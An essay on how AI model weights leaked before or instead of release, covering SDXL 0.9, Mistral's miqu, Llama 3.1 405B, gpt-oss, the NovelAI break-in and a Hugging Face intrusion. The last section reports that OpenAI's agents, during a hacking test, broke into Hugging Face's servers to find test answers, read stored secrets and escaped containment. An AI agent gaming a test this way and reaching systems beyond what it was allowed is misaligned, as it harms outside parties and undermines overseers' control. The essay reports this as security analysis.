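SDXL was a larger successor to Stable Diffusion. On 22 June 2023, Stability AI opened applications for the research weights of version 0.9 and gave a mid-July target for releasing version 1.0, marked "TBC" (to be confirmed). Two accounts from early July give the version 1.0 date as 18 July. SDXL 0.9 is therefore one of the few leaks where the developer gave out copies and published a rough end date for the closed period on the same day.

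Stability AI's *SDXL 0.9 Research License Agreement* prohibited recipients from publishing, hosting or distributing the weights, or any altered version of them, without written permission. The license was personal and ended automatically if the recipient broke its terms. This gave Stability grounds to act against a leaker it could identify, but it didn't stop anyone from copying the file.

Some testers and community creators had early access along with academics, according to the SDXL guide from Civitai (2023), a site where people share image models. Giving them a head start made commercial sense, because their add-ons would make the new model more attractive at launch. But it increased the number of people with copies, and the request for an academic email address gave a poor idea of who they were.

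SDXL 0.9 probably leaked on Wednesday 5 July, though Thursday 6 July is also possible. Civitai's guide, published on 7 July, recorded that the model had reached torrent sites. Aituts' *Stable Diffusion XL LEAK + Midjourney V6 coming NEXT month*, an email newsletter, reported that the model had leaked "one day ago" and was spreading rapidly. The newsletter is undated, but it mentions that a New York City law against biased hiring software had taken effect the day before. The city began enforcing that law on 5 July, so the newsletter probably went out on 6 July, which would put the leak on 5 July. Newsletters can be imprecise about timing, so the leak may have happened a day later.

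The planned closed period ran from 22 June to 18 July, or 26 days. If the weights leaked on 6 July, they had stayed private for 14 days and the leak cut off the remaining 12, or 46%. If they leaked on 5 July, the loss was 13 days, or half. Stability had originally said only "mid-July", and a planned release on 15 July would lower the loss to nine or ten days out of 23. These counts assume the first applicants received the files on the day of the announcement. If approval took a few days, they kept the files private for even less time.

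The download was 91.3 GB, according to Aituts. The complete system had 6.6 billion weights, which take up about 26 GB even at four bytes each, so the download probably included several versions of the same files. The model's size did little to limit who could run it, since Stability had designed SDXL 0.9 for an Nvidia graphics card with 8 GB of memory. Hobbyists later reported using it with 6 GB. One ran it on a 2 GB card, though a single picture took nearly two hours and the computer more or less froze while it ran.

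Software was a bigger obstacle for a few days, because the leaked model didn't work with AUTOMATIC1111, the most popular program for running Stable Diffusion. While that program's developer rushed to add support, people used the less familiar ComfyUI.

The leak also put downloaders at risk. Civitai warned that malicious files were circulating under SDXL's name and told readers to avoid any ending in .ckpt, an older format that can contain code as well as weights. Stability was using only a safer format called safetensors. People looking for an unauthorised copy had no official page to compare it with, so a warning like this was about the best protection available. Civitai had uploaded the real model to its own site but was keeping it closed until Stability gave permission, although anyone who could use a torrent could already get it.

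### How Stability responded

Joe Penna, a core member of the company, asked in a Reddit discussion of the leak, "Am I proud of y'all, or... opposite of proud?" Another commenter called leaking the model before its release "a beautiful tradition." Neither seemed to regard the leak as a security emergency.

Stability itself soon loosened the restriction. On 9 July, Civitai recorded that anyone could download version 0.9 from Hugging Face, still under the research licence, and that the change had come without an official announcement. The application form was back two days later, but Stability was accepting everyone who filled it in. The form still made people agree to the terms, which may have been its purpose by then.

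Only three or four days therefore passed between the leak and a public download. If Stability had intended to open version 0.9 that weekend anyway, the leak shortened the closed period by only those days. If the leak prompted the decision, 12 or 13 days is a fairer estimate. The second explanation seems more likely, because Stability had said that version 0.9 would be for research only until the general release, and it had no obvious reason to change this a week and a half before the target date. But Civitai didn't give Stability's reason for the change in its guide.

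The plan for 18 July was also becoming less certain. Civitai reported that Stability now said it might release something between versions 0.9 and 1.0 that day, and that the company's information "changes daily". Staff may have been trying to finish work sooner than planned, but ordinary problems before a launch could have caused the same confusion. The leak didn't make the finished model arrive early. Stability released version 1.0 on 26 July, eight days after the date Civitai and Aituts had given and about three weeks after the leak.

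### Why a leaked test version was not the finished model

Version 1.0 differed from version 0.9. In a Reddit thread started by the user lashman on release day, Penna listed the changes: "New base. New refiner. New VAE. And a bonus LoRA!" The base model creates the picture in a compressed form, and the refiner, a second model, adds finer detail. The VAE, or variational autoencoder, converts between the compressed form and pixels. A LoRA is a small add-on file that changes how a model behaves without replacing all its weights.

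Penna expected people to post comparisons in which version 0.9 looked better, and he told the others to reply that version 1.0 "was designed to be easier to finetune". Ease of finetuning matters for an open image model because hobbyists train their own versions for particular styles or subjects, and many users prefer those to the original. The company was about to replace the leaked weights, so anyone who started finetuning them might have to repeat the work.

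The licences also differed. Businesses couldn't legally use version 0.9 in a product, so the torrent was of little use to companies that cared about the law. Aituts reported that many ordinary users were also happy to wait a week or so for the official release, because they expected it to fix a lot of bugs. Stability evidently still had an audience on release day, when people in the Reddit thread were refreshing the download page and complaining that the weights hadn't appeared yet, even though version 0.9 had been easy to get for weeks.

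The leak of version 0.9 didn't defeat the purpose of the closed period either, because most of the feedback Stability wanted could come from people using its own services, who didn't need the weights. During the earlier beta, which began on 13 April, nearly 7,000 people had generated more than 700,000 images and entered over 54,000 of them in contests. By the release of version 1.0, Penna could cite hundreds of thousands of votes from blind comparisons, in which people chose between pictures without knowing which model had made them.

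A developer that held back weights for safety would be in a worse position. If a leaked test version can already do the dangerous thing, defenders lose their head start, however much the final version improves on it. The leaked copy may even be more dangerous than the final version, because developers often leave safety work until late. People who didn't want the safeguards could then keep using the leaked copy.

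With Stability's models, even this difference was small, because the main safeguards were outside the weights. SDXL's official code added an invisible watermark to each picture so that software could recognise it as AI-generated. A participant in the release-day thread had looked at the code for an earlier Stable Diffusion model and found that it added the watermark after the model had finished. He expected SDXL's watermark to be just as easy to remove. If he was right, anyone writing their own program could leave it out with version 1.0 as well as with the leaked version 0.9.

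## How a customer's copy of a Mistral model became miqu in January 2024

In January 2024, someone using the name "Miqu Dev" posted a language model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face without explanation. It was a model that Mistral, an AI company in Paris, had given to a few early customers. Meta had shared LLaMA much more widely, with thousands of researchers, but both leaks seem to have started with one person who had access and shared the file.

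### The upload and the search for its maker

The uploader, miqudev, created the Hugging Face page for *miqu-1-70b* and added the first weight file on 26 January, according to the page's change log. VentureBeat dated the upload to "on or about January 28", the day an anonymous user posted a link on 4chan. Both dates could be right, since Hugging Face lets people prepare a page privately before making it public. The files were certainly public by 28 January, when alpindale published a version in another format as *miqu-1-70b-pytorch*.

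Users had few clues about miqu's origin. In the original description, which survives in Hugging Face's *Create README.md*, the uploader called miqu the "first model in the potential series" and recommended some settings, but didn't say who had trained it. The uploader did specify Mistral's prompt format, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's answer. The name was another hint. Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at JPMorgan, wondered whether "miqu" was short for "MIstral QUantized".

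In *Model*, a discussion attached to the Hugging Face page, people also guessed that somebody had combined several models or trained one on answers from Mistral Medium, the company's best commercial model. On 30 January, an X user called Teortaxes compared miqu with Mistral Medium on Perplexity Labs, a website where anyone could try it. Dataconomy reported that the two phrased their answers identically, even in Russian, and that Teortaxes didn't believe a prankster could have arranged that. This was good evidence of a connection, but a model trained on Medium's answers might also have picked up its phrasing. Some people suspected Mistral of leaking the model for publicity, because the company had launched its previous open model, Mixtral, by posting a torrent.

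Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak on 31 January. He wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" copy of an old model. He said Mistral had made the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2 as soon as it had access to its whole computing cluster, so that it could quickly start working with a few selected customers. Mistral appears to have continued training Meta's published weights instead of starting from scratch.

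Mensch didn't name the employee or the customer, and he didn't call the leak accidental. The invented name and carefully written settings make an accident unlikely, although Dataconomy described it as one.

Mensch also did not say that miqu was Mistral Medium. According to Second State, a company that makes software for running models, many people took his post as a subtle confirmation that it was. It seems more likely that miqu was an early relative of Medium, because Mensch described it as old and said Mistral had made good progress since.

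### Why a customer had the weights at all

A company that sells access to a model can normally keep the weights private, because customers only need the model's outputs. Mistral's founders instead made it a selling point, in a memo they showed investors, that customers would always have access to a model's weights, whether the model was open-source or licensed. Smith and Lewin (2023) reported on the memo in *See the pitch memo that raised €105m for four-week-old startup Mistral*, and a copy later appeared online as Mistral AI's *mistral.ai strategic memo* (2024).

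They gave several reasons. A business that uses a hosted model has to send its data, and perhaps its customers' personal details, to someone else's servers, which may be under another country's laws. It also can't inspect a secret model before using it where mistakes are dangerous. And engineers can connect a model more closely to databases or image systems if they have access to its internals than if they can only pass text back and forth.

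Regulated firms care about where their data goes. BNP Paribas (2024), a French bank that began experimenting with Mistral's models in September 2023, cited controlled deployment on its own premises as an advantage of working with the company. Nothing connects the bank with the leak. But on-premises deployment gives the customer a working copy of the model, so each customer that used it became another holder of the weights.

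The founders also planned to give outside integrators, firms that fit software into a client's systems, full access to Mistral's best non-open model. Two of the founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, had led work on LLaMA at Meta, so they presumably knew how easily weights could spread.

### What Mistral intended, and for how long

Mistral doesn't appear to have announced an open release of this model. In September 2023, Mensch said some of the company's models would be open and customers would pay for others, and the investor memo reserved the strongest ones for "negotiated access". As with LLaMA, the closed period had no planned end date, so we can't calculate what share of it was lost, and the leak is evidence only about whether customers can keep a copy confidential.

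Mistral seems to have kept the model private for commercial reasons. Its founders had told investors that they would release models in stages and let a "red team" look for bad behaviour first, but Mensch didn't mention safety when he confirmed the leak.

Mensch said that pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text, had finished on the day Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B. Smith (2023), in *‘The economics of trading equity for compute are not great’*, reported that release on 27 September 2023. If customers received the model only after pretraining ended, they kept it private for at most 121 days before the first upload. The period could have been much shorter, because Mensch didn't say when customers received their copies. Smith reported that Mistral had four clients in September, but the leaker's employer may have become a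 client later.

Mensch also wrote that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly". This is hard to reconcile with "a few selected customers" unless he meant that the company took few precautions. If so, four months is a poor guide to how long customers would keep a carefully guarded model from leaking.

### The quantised copy and the rebuilt one

The leaker, miqudev, uploaded three versions, of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 GB, all of them quantised. Miqu has about 69 billion weights, which would take up 138 GB at the usual 16 bits each, but the largest leaked version used fewer than six bits per weight.

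Quantisation is a kind of rounding. In a simple version, a program divides the weights into small blocks, records the range of values in each block, and stores each weight as a position on a scale covering that range. Five bits allow 32 positions. If a block's weights run from −0.1 to 0.1, the positions are about 0.0065 apart, so weights of 0.0231 and 0.0240 get the same position, and the program later reads both as 0.0226. The model still works because errors this small usually don't change its answers much, but nobody can recover the difference between those two weights from the file.

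Low-precision weights are as useful to people who download a leaked model as they are to customers. Hobbyists had needed about a week to get the smallest LLaMA model running on a laptop, but miqu already worked with llama.cpp, the program they had used. By 1 February, Second State was running it in its office on a Jetson, a small Nvidia computer. Another user reported running it without a graphics card, on a rented server that cost $30 a month, and getting answers to short queries in under a minute.

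The format was less convenient for fine-tuning because most training tools expect 16-bit files for PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. Alpindale's conversion was a first attempt to solve this. A user called 152334H then published a better one, which Featherless AI's *152334H/miqu-1-70b-sf* (2024) dates to 30 January. The method was to read each weight in the five-bit file as its rounded value and store that value in 16 bits.

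Labonne called the result "a good unquantized version", but only the format was unquantized. A weight that quantization had rounded from 0.0231 to 0.0226 was still 0.0226, and now took up three times as much space. One user objected that adding precision was like making a blurry picture sharp. Another agreed that the picture was just as blurry, but said that people could now edit it in Photoshop.

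The rebuilt model's Hugging Face page, *added NOMERGE license*, lists 25 fine-tuned versions, 13 adapters (small add-on files), 14 new quantised copies and 50 merges, which combine a model's weights with those of others. 152334H, who rebuilt the leaked model, had attached a licence that forbade merging without permission. Unless most of the people who made the merges asked first, 152334H had about as little control over how others used the model as Mistral did.

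A developer that gives customers only low-precision copies holds back its best version. People still ran, altered and built on miqu despite the lost precision, and the smaller files were easier to share.

### What the watermark could do

A watermark in a model's weights is a hidden pattern that the developer can recognise. In principle, a developer could add one by making tiny changes to certain weights, or by training the model to give an odd answer to a secret question. If each customer's copy has a different pattern, the developer can use it to identify which customer received the copy that leaked. If all the copies have the same pattern, the watermark shows only that the file came from the developer.

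Mensch didn't explain which kind of watermark Mistral used or whether it had led the company to the customer. He described the source five days after the first upload, which would fit a watermark trace, but the customer might equally have noticed the leak and admitted it. A customer-specific watermark also can't identify which employee copied the file unless the customer keeps records of who had access.

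In *Might consider attribution*, another discussion on miqu's Hugging Face page, someone asked whether the leaker had avoided the watermark by quantising the model. A second user replied that the version Mistral gave its partners was already quantised. This user offered no proof, but the answer fits Mensch's description of the leaked copy as both quantised and watermarked. The same user thought the leaker might have made the smaller files by quantising that copy again.

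Whether a watermark would survive a second rounding of the weights probably depends on its design. Rounding could erase a pattern made of differences as small as the one between 0.0231 and 0.0240. A trained response to a secret question is more likely to survive, because the developer looks for it in the model's behaviour rather than in individual weights.

A watermark of this kind can deter a leaker who knows about it and expects to be caught, and it can help the developer decide whom to stop supplying, but it doesn't prevent anyone from copying, running or fine-tuning the model. A watermark inside the weights would be harder to remove than the personal download link in the LLaMA torrent. But people had already converted and tested miqu before they learned from Mensch's post that it had a watermark.

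### How Mistral responded

Mistral doesn't seem to have asked Hugging Face to remove the files. VentureBeat found the page still up after Mensch's post, and The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that the company apparently had no plans to take it down. Mensch left the message "Might consider attribution" on the page as a proposed edit to the model's description, though news reports treated it as a comment. miqudev accepted the edit, so the page's history lists Mistral's chief executive as a contributor.

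The only request for removal in the Hugging Face page's discussions came from a user, who argued in *Ethical issue(s)* that leaving the model up would be disrespectful to Mistral and would discourage other companies from contributing to the site. Others promptly offered to upload the files again or share them by torrent. All three files were still on the page about a year later.

Most people in the discussion under Mensch's edit praised his good humour, and many asked him to publish the 16-bit original as well. One user was furious with them. He said that this was a stolen early-access model, that it might have had serious faults nobody had found yet, and that people who treated a company's generosity as an entitlement would drive others away from open source.

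That objection resembles Biderman's worry after the LLaMA leak, but Mistral had good reasons to be relaxed. The model was old, a takedown would have failed, and a legal fight would have annoyed the developers Mistral wanted in its community. Businesses that needed a licence and support still had to get them from Mistral. None of these reasons would apply to a developer that kept a model private because it was dangerous.

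### What the public gained

On 30 January an X user called N8 Programs reported that miqu scored 83.5 on EQ-Bench, a test of how well a model judges the emotions of characters in a dialogue. According to the post, which TechBriefly's *Mistral Medium leak unveils Miqu 70b and Mistral 70b* (2024) reproduces, only GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, did better. Another user put miqu just behind Mistral Medium on MT-bench, which grades conversations, and at about 61% on HumanEval, a programming test. The rebuilt version scored 75.49% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. In Hugging Face's *Senku 70B Full GGUF*, the maker of one fine-tuned version claimed 84.89 on EQ-Bench, slightly above the leaked file's score.

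Different people produced these scores by testing different copies, mostly ones they had made themselves. N8 Programs also found that the four-bit copy beat Mistral Medium on EQ-Bench, which would be surprising if miqu was an older, rougher version of the same model. The result may have more to do with how EQ-Bench measures models than with miqu's ability.

The fairest comparison is with Mixtral, which Mistral had released openly in December 2023. The Decoder reported that miqu matched or beat Mixtral in most of the first tests. Miqu was probably much slower, though. Willison noted in *Mixtral of experts* that Mistral claimed Mixtral ran six times faster than Llama 2 70B, and miqu was based on that model and about the same size. One commenter on Slashdot's *Mistral Confirms New Open Source AI Model Nearing GPT-4 Performance* had tried miqu and thought it was a middling 70B model that refused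 too many requests.

The leak therefore gave the public a somewhat better model than the best one it could already download, though the new model answered slowly and came without a licence. If miqu was close to Mistral Medium, people could already get similar answers online. With the weights, they could also run the model privately and change it, and the many fine-tuned versions suggest that hobbyists valued this. There is no sign that the leak gave anyone a dangerous ability that Mixtral lacked.

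## Llama 3.1 405B and gpt-oss, exposed days before launch

Meta and OpenAI had both promised open-weight releases when material from each leaked shortly before launch, whereas Mistral had announced no plan to publish the model that became miqu. The weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reportedly reached 4chan on 22 July 2024, one day before Meta published them. Details of OpenAI's gpt-oss models leaked a few days before their release on 5 August 2025, but it is unclear whether anyone also copied the weights.

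### Why the last days are risky

A developer that publishes a model wants people to be able to use it immediately, so other companies have to start work before launch day. The hosting site needs the files on its servers, cloud companies that will sell access need to test the model on their own machines, and people who write software for running models need to know how it is built.

Meta's launch text for Llama 3.1, which Notebookcheck reproduced, listed more than 25 partners with services available on the first day, including Amazon's cloud business, Nvidia, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure. IBM's *Meta releases new Llama 3.1 models, including highly anticipated 405B parameter variant* announced that the largest model was available on IBM's own platform that same Tuesday. AINews' *Llama 3.1* (2024), an issue of a daily newsletter for AI developers, described a coordinated launch across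 nearly every company that runs models for others. Many of these companies probably had the files beforehand, since they could hardly have loaded, tested and priced such a large model in a few hours. Meta doesn't seem to have said when it gave them the files.

Without this preparation, a newly launched model may not run in the programs people use. AINews' *Llama 3.1 Leaks* (2024), published the day before Llama 3.1's launch, includes a complaint from a user of LM Studio, a program for running models at home. LM Studio couldn't load a model because llama.cpp, the software it relies on, didn't recognise how the model split up text. Another user explained that newly released models wouldn't work until llama.cpp added support for them.

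More parties receive the weights just before launch, and each has to keep the files private while setting up pages and services that will soon be public. On a hosting site, a single setting may determine whether a page is private or public.

Far more people are also looking for leaks in the days before a launch. A page accidentally public for an hour six months earlier might go unnoticed, but on 22 July 2024 the editor of AINews complained that the Llama leaks were all the community was talking about.

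Developers could give out fewer early copies of the weights. Someone adding support for a new model to a program mostly needs the model's design, and could test the code on a file of the right shape filled with random numbers. But a cloud company needs the real weights to check that the model's answers are right.

### The Llama 3.1 405B weights

Meta released the two smaller Llama 3 models in April 2024 and said that one with more than 400 billion weights was still in training. By 22 July, people expected Meta to release the larger model the next day. The licence on Meta's download page, *Llama-3.1-405B* (2024), gives 23 July as the release date.

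GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*, a newsletter from launch day, reported that Llama 3.1 405B had "allegedly" leaked on Hugging Face the day before and that people could download the model, at almost 820 GB, through 4chan. Wallstreetcn's *Meta's Llama-3.1-405B leaked, available for download, outperforming GPT-4o!* (2024) described a magnet link for a 763.84 GB torrent and added that the Hugging Face copy was no longer available.

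The two sizes are probably the same. Some software counts a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes instead of a billion, and 763.84 of those gigabytes are about 820 billion bytes. At the usual 16 bits each, 405 billion weights take up 810 billion bytes, so the torrent was about the right size for the complete model.

This is weaker evidence than the direct comparison of files that confirmed the LLaMA leak in 2023. There is also a chat message in which someone called AlpinDale, the name used by the person who first converted miqu, reportedly described the model's design and noted that it couldn't draw unicorns, which suggests that AlpinDale had run it. But AINews summarizes chat rooms automatically, and its summaries can garble what people wrote.

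According to those summaries, the file was the base model, the version before a developer trains it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Meta also published the base model the next day, so anyone who wanted a version without trained refusals had to wait only a day for an official one. The blogger thezvi, in *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, welcomed having direct access to the base model.

Few people could have done much with the torrent before launch. Wallstreetcn reported a download speed of around 14 MB a second. At that speed the whole file takes about 16 hours, so someone who started late on 22 July would have finished on launch day.

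Anyone who downloaded Llama 3.1 405B would also have needed hardware that could run it. Users in a chat room that AINews covered calculated that the model would take about 410 GB of memory at 8 bits per weight and 205 GB at 4 bits. Even the 4-bit version would need nine 24 GB graphics cards, more than almost anyone has at home.

### Two leaks, and where they came from

A table of Llama 3.1's test scores leaked on the same day as the weights, and some reports conflate the two leaks. Dataconomy's *Meta AI Llama 3.1 405B beats GPT-4o* (2024) and Neowin's *Leaked benchmarks suggest Meta Llama 3.1 405B model may outperform OpenAI's GPT-4o* (2024) both covered the table and credited the Reddit forum LocalLLaMA, but neither mentioned leaked weights. In Dataconomy's version, the 405B model beat GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, on ten of thirteen tests. It did worse on the programming test HumanEval,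 scoring 85.4% to GPT-4o's 92.1%.

The scores spoiled part of Meta's announcement, but they didn't end the closed period, because nobody can run a table of scores.

AINews reported that people traced the table to an Azure GitHub repository. If they were right, Microsoft had either tested the model before launch or received somebody else's results. That would fit with partners having early access, but it wouldn't show that the weights leaked from Microsoft. Wallstreetcn repeated the Azure link as a reason to believe in "this leak event" without distinguishing the leak of the scores from the leak of the model.

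The usual explanation for how the weights leaked is that somebody accidentally made a Hugging Face page public. AINews and NewBeeNLP both gave this explanation. *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM*, NewBeeNLP's condensed repost, said the page's owner apparently failed to make it private in time. It didn't identify the owner, who could have been Meta, a partner or someone else with a copy. GenAI360 put the word "accidentally" in quotation marks.

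An accident is plausible, since people were preparing pages for the next day's launch. But none of these accounts quotes Meta, Microsoft or Hugging Face confirming where the weights or the scores came from.

There is no direct evidence that Meta leaked Llama 3.1 405B on purpose in 2024, though Wallstreetcn wondered whether it had and called this an "old tradition" that went back to the first LLaMA. The first LLaMA is a poor precedent because its torrent contained an individual download link that Meta had sent to the leaker.

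The leak ended Meta's closed period one day early. How much of the period this cut off depends on when the first partner received the weights, which isn't public. It would be about 7% if the partner received them two weeks before launch, or about 3% if a month before.

### OpenAI's delays

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI twice postponed its first open-weight model since GPT-2 in 2019. According to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025), the company had planned to release it in June, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained the first delay by saying the team needed more time because of "something unexpected and quite amazing".

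The second delay was about safety. Altman wrote around 11 July that OpenAI had planned to launch the model the following week but needed time for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". He didn't know how long this would take. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes his reason for caution: "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." Aidan Clark wrote similarly in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) that this model "can't be deprecated", or retired.

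OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August, along with a model card (2025) that described safety as foundational to its approach to open models. The safety delay had added 18 to 22 days, depending on which day of the planned week OpenAI would otherwise have chosen. There is no sign that anyone outside the company obtained the weights during the first two weeks of the delay. The exposure came around 1 August, when OpenAI had presumably decided to publish and was preparing the launch.

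### What got out of gpt-oss

Online repositories for the gpt-oss models reportedly became visible around 1 August and were soon deleted. In its launch post, *Introducing gpt-oss*, OpenAI acknowledged at least a partial leak. One of the post's sample prompts tells gpt-oss-120b that "some details about you have leaked onto the internet in the last couple days" and asks it to work out how many experts it has per layer.

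Experts are separate groups of weights inside a model. Only a few are active at any moment, which saves computing power. Programs usually read the number of experts from a small configuration file before they load the weights. Somebody who saw only that file could have learned the number and posted it, but couldn't have run the model.

On the page for the published *gpt-oss-120b*, the folder of original weights contains a main configuration file of 377 bytes and seven weight files. The first weight file is 10.5 GB, about 28 million times larger than the configuration file. A person could copy the configuration in a screenshot, but copying the weights would require downloading all seven files, which may not have been in the exposed repositories.

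It is unclear whether anyone copied complete, usable weights before 5 August. The files were deleted quickly, but at the speed Wallstreetcn reported for the Llama torrent, downloading seven files of 10.5 GB would take just under an hour and a half, and many connections are faster. OpenAI's prompt mentions only details, but it was an example of the model's reasoning, not an account of a security incident.

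Probably only the design of gpt-oss leaked. A complete copy would have been easy to use and hard to keep secret, because gpt-oss is much smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025) reports that the larger model fits on one data-centre processor and the smaller one runs within 16 GB of memory. OpenAI had already stored both models at about 4 bits per weight, so hobbyists wouldn't have needed to make a quantised copy first. People were running and converting miqu within days of its upload, and a working model from OpenAI would have attracted far more attention. Still, someone may have kept a copy without telling anyone.

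OpenAI's closed period lasted as long as it intended if only configuration files leaked. If the weights leaked too, the period was cut short by about four days, or roughly a fifth of the delay OpenAI had added for safety work.

### What a few lost days cost

Defenders lose very little when a model arrives one to four days early. A software company might patch an urgent flaw in that time, but most of the preparation that Toner wants takes months or years. The models' abilities also weren't all new. OpenAI claimed that gpt-oss-120b matched or exceeded o4-mini, a model it already offered as a service, on competition programming and general problem solving. The open version removed OpenAI's control over how people used those abilities, but OpenAI was about to give up that control anyway.

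Meta's launch also included Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard, separate safety tools for people building products with the model. Anyone using the leaked weights went without them for a day. Even after launch, a person who wanted to misuse the model could leave them out, as they could with Stable Diffusion's picture filter.

The Llama 3.1 405B and gpt-oss leaks came only days before launch, which a simple count of leaks doesn't show. If a developer plans to keep a model's weights private for 180 days and they leak on day 179, defenders still get more than 99% of the promised time. In a yes-or-no tally, that leak would count as a failure just like the first LLaMA, whose weights stayed private for a week at most. Treating Llama 3.1 405B or gpt-oss as equivalent to LLaMA would make planned delays look much less reliable than they are.

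The risk of a leak during launch preparation doesn't grow much with the length of the closed period, because a developer has to set up download pages and supply its partners only once per release, whether it has held the weights for a month or a year. A longer closed period does give employees and intruders more time to take the file.

A leak in the last days before launch does matter if the developer is still deciding whether to publish. In mid-July 2025, OpenAI was reviewing high-risk areas and didn't know when it would finish. If the full weights had leaked then and the review had later found something serious, it would have been too late to fix the model before release or cancel the release. A developer can avoid most of this danger by finishing its safety review before it uploads the weights to a hosting site or sends them to partners, even if that leaves less time to prepare a smooth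 launch.

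## Break-ins and unauthorised access at NovelAI, Hugging Face and Anthropic

LLaMA, SDXL 0.9 and miqu all seem to have leaked through somebody who had received a copy. Developers can prevent such leaks by giving out no copies and keeping the weights on their own servers, but somebody can still steal the file. Keeping weights in-house also still involves outsiders, because AI companies rent storage, keep code on other firms' sites and bring in contractors. An outside company was involved in each of the incidents at NovelAI, Hugging Face and Anthropic.

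### NovelAI, October 2022

NovelAI is a subscription service for writing stories and making anime-style pictures with AI. Its owner, Anlatan, launched the image generator on 3 October 2022 as a closed deployment, without announcing any plan to publish the weights.

A few days later, the company announced that somebody had broken into its GitHub account and other code repositories on 6 October. It described the stolen material as proprietary software and source code, but the theft also included weights. In a copyright notice to GitHub, Anlatan complained that a user was distributing "our model and development code".

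The break-in happened only three days after outsiders could first use NovelAI's image model. This interval isn't comparable to LLaMA's week, because an intruder could have taken NovelAI's model before it launched.

Takedowns were about as effective for NovelAI as they had been for Meta. Anlatan wrote that this was the second time it had caught the same user. The repositories didn't need to hold the large files because their introductory pages linked to downloads elsewhere. The repositories also contained the company's backend, the software that runs the service behind the website.

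NovelAI had built its image model from Stable Diffusion, which ran on home graphics cards, so people who found the download could use it without paying for a subscription. The damage was mainly commercial, because Stable Diffusion had been public since August and a better anime generator didn't give anyone a new kind of dangerous ability. NovelAI had no open release planned, so no share of a closed period can be calculated.

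The case does show that a closed deployment keeps weights private only if every place the company stores them is secure. NovelAI's customers couldn't download the weights from the website, but that restriction didn't stop an intruder who got in through the repositories.

### What OpenAI's agents reached at Hugging Face

Developers can keep unreleased models on private Hugging Face pages. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) wrote that all the evidence suggested the agents were "hyperfocused" on solving it, and its account doesn't report that they took anybody's private model.

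Hugging Face's first official statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials (the passwords and digital keys that the company's services use). The company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, but it was still working out whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. The finding on tampering was good news for people who download models, since an altered file could harm them. It does not rule out a leak, because a thief can copy a file without changing it.

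*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later, much more specific finding by Hugging Face that the only customer content accessed was five datasets, which appeared to be connected with the hacking test. The intruders had also read some technical records of search queries, but no other customer-facing models or datasets were affected. If the finding is right, the agents didn't open any customer's private weights.

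In late August, OpenAI's technical report described how the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and had full control of at least one machine, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also downloaded four private code repositories. Downloading code was not a weight leak, and the repositories were presumably Hugging Face's own, since the company had counted only the five datasets as customer content.

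So neither company has reported a leak of private weights, and the incident shouldn't count as one. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that finding no bulk extraction in the reviewed logs doesn't prove that "nothing left the environment". That caution is fair, but a hidden theft of weights is unlikely here because the agents were looking for test answers, and taking another company's unreleased language model would have distracted them from that.

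The agents were inside several of Hugging Face's internal clusters over a weekend, which would have given an intruder who did want weights plenty of time to copy them. At 14 MB a second, the speed one report gave for the Llama 3.1 405B torrent, an intruder could copy about 2.4 TB in 48 hours, or nearly three models of that size. Connections between data centres are usually much faster.

Axios reported that the agents had also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. The company does not appear to have lost any weights, but it had failed to contain programs running on its own machines, despite being one of the best-funded laboratories in the world. It later deactivated and encrypted the most capable model involved, an internal prototype it had never intended to release, and restricted researchers' access to it.

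### One host, many closed periods

Hugging Face had dealt with unauthorised access before, in 2024, when it warned that somebody might have obtained secrets from Spaces, where people share AI apps. Dataconomy (2024) reported that the company cancelled the affected access tokens and advised users to replace theirs with new ones that allow tighter control. A token is a code that a program uses instead of a password. Depending on its permissions, it may let anyone who has it open a private model.

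A developer can protect its own tokens, but it can do little about an intruder who controls the host and may be able to read many customers' files without attacking any customer individually. OpenAI was among those potentially affected, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July "in its capacity as a Hugging Face customer" to ask about its own data. By 21 July, OpenAI had established that the intruders were its own models.

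Sharing a host changes the pattern of losses more than the average. Suppose that ten developers store unreleased weights separately and that each has a 2% chance of a break-in during the year. The chance that at least one of them loses its weights is about 18%, but the chance that all ten do is practically zero. If all ten use one host with the same 2% chance, and a break-in exposes everything, there is a 98% chance that nobody loses anything and a 2% chance that everybody does. The expected number of stolen models is 0.2 in both cases. (These chances are invented, and a real break-in may reach only some of the files, as this one did.)

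The second pattern is worse for defenders. They can probably cope with one model arriving early, but the same security staff would have to deal with ten at once. The effect would also depend on which developers were in a closed period that week. When the agents got into Hugging Face, Moonshot was about two weeks from publishing the weights of Kimi K3, and Thinking Machines was still holding back Inkling-Small. If both had already uploaded their files privately, both closed periods would have depended on how Hugging Face responded to the intrusion.

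A small developer could still face a lower risk of theft with a good shared host than with its own storage, even though sharing a host ties its risk to everybody else's. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, removed the intruder, replaced the affected credentials and called in outside investigators. A ten-person laboratory with nobody on duty at the weekend might not have noticed the intrusion at all.

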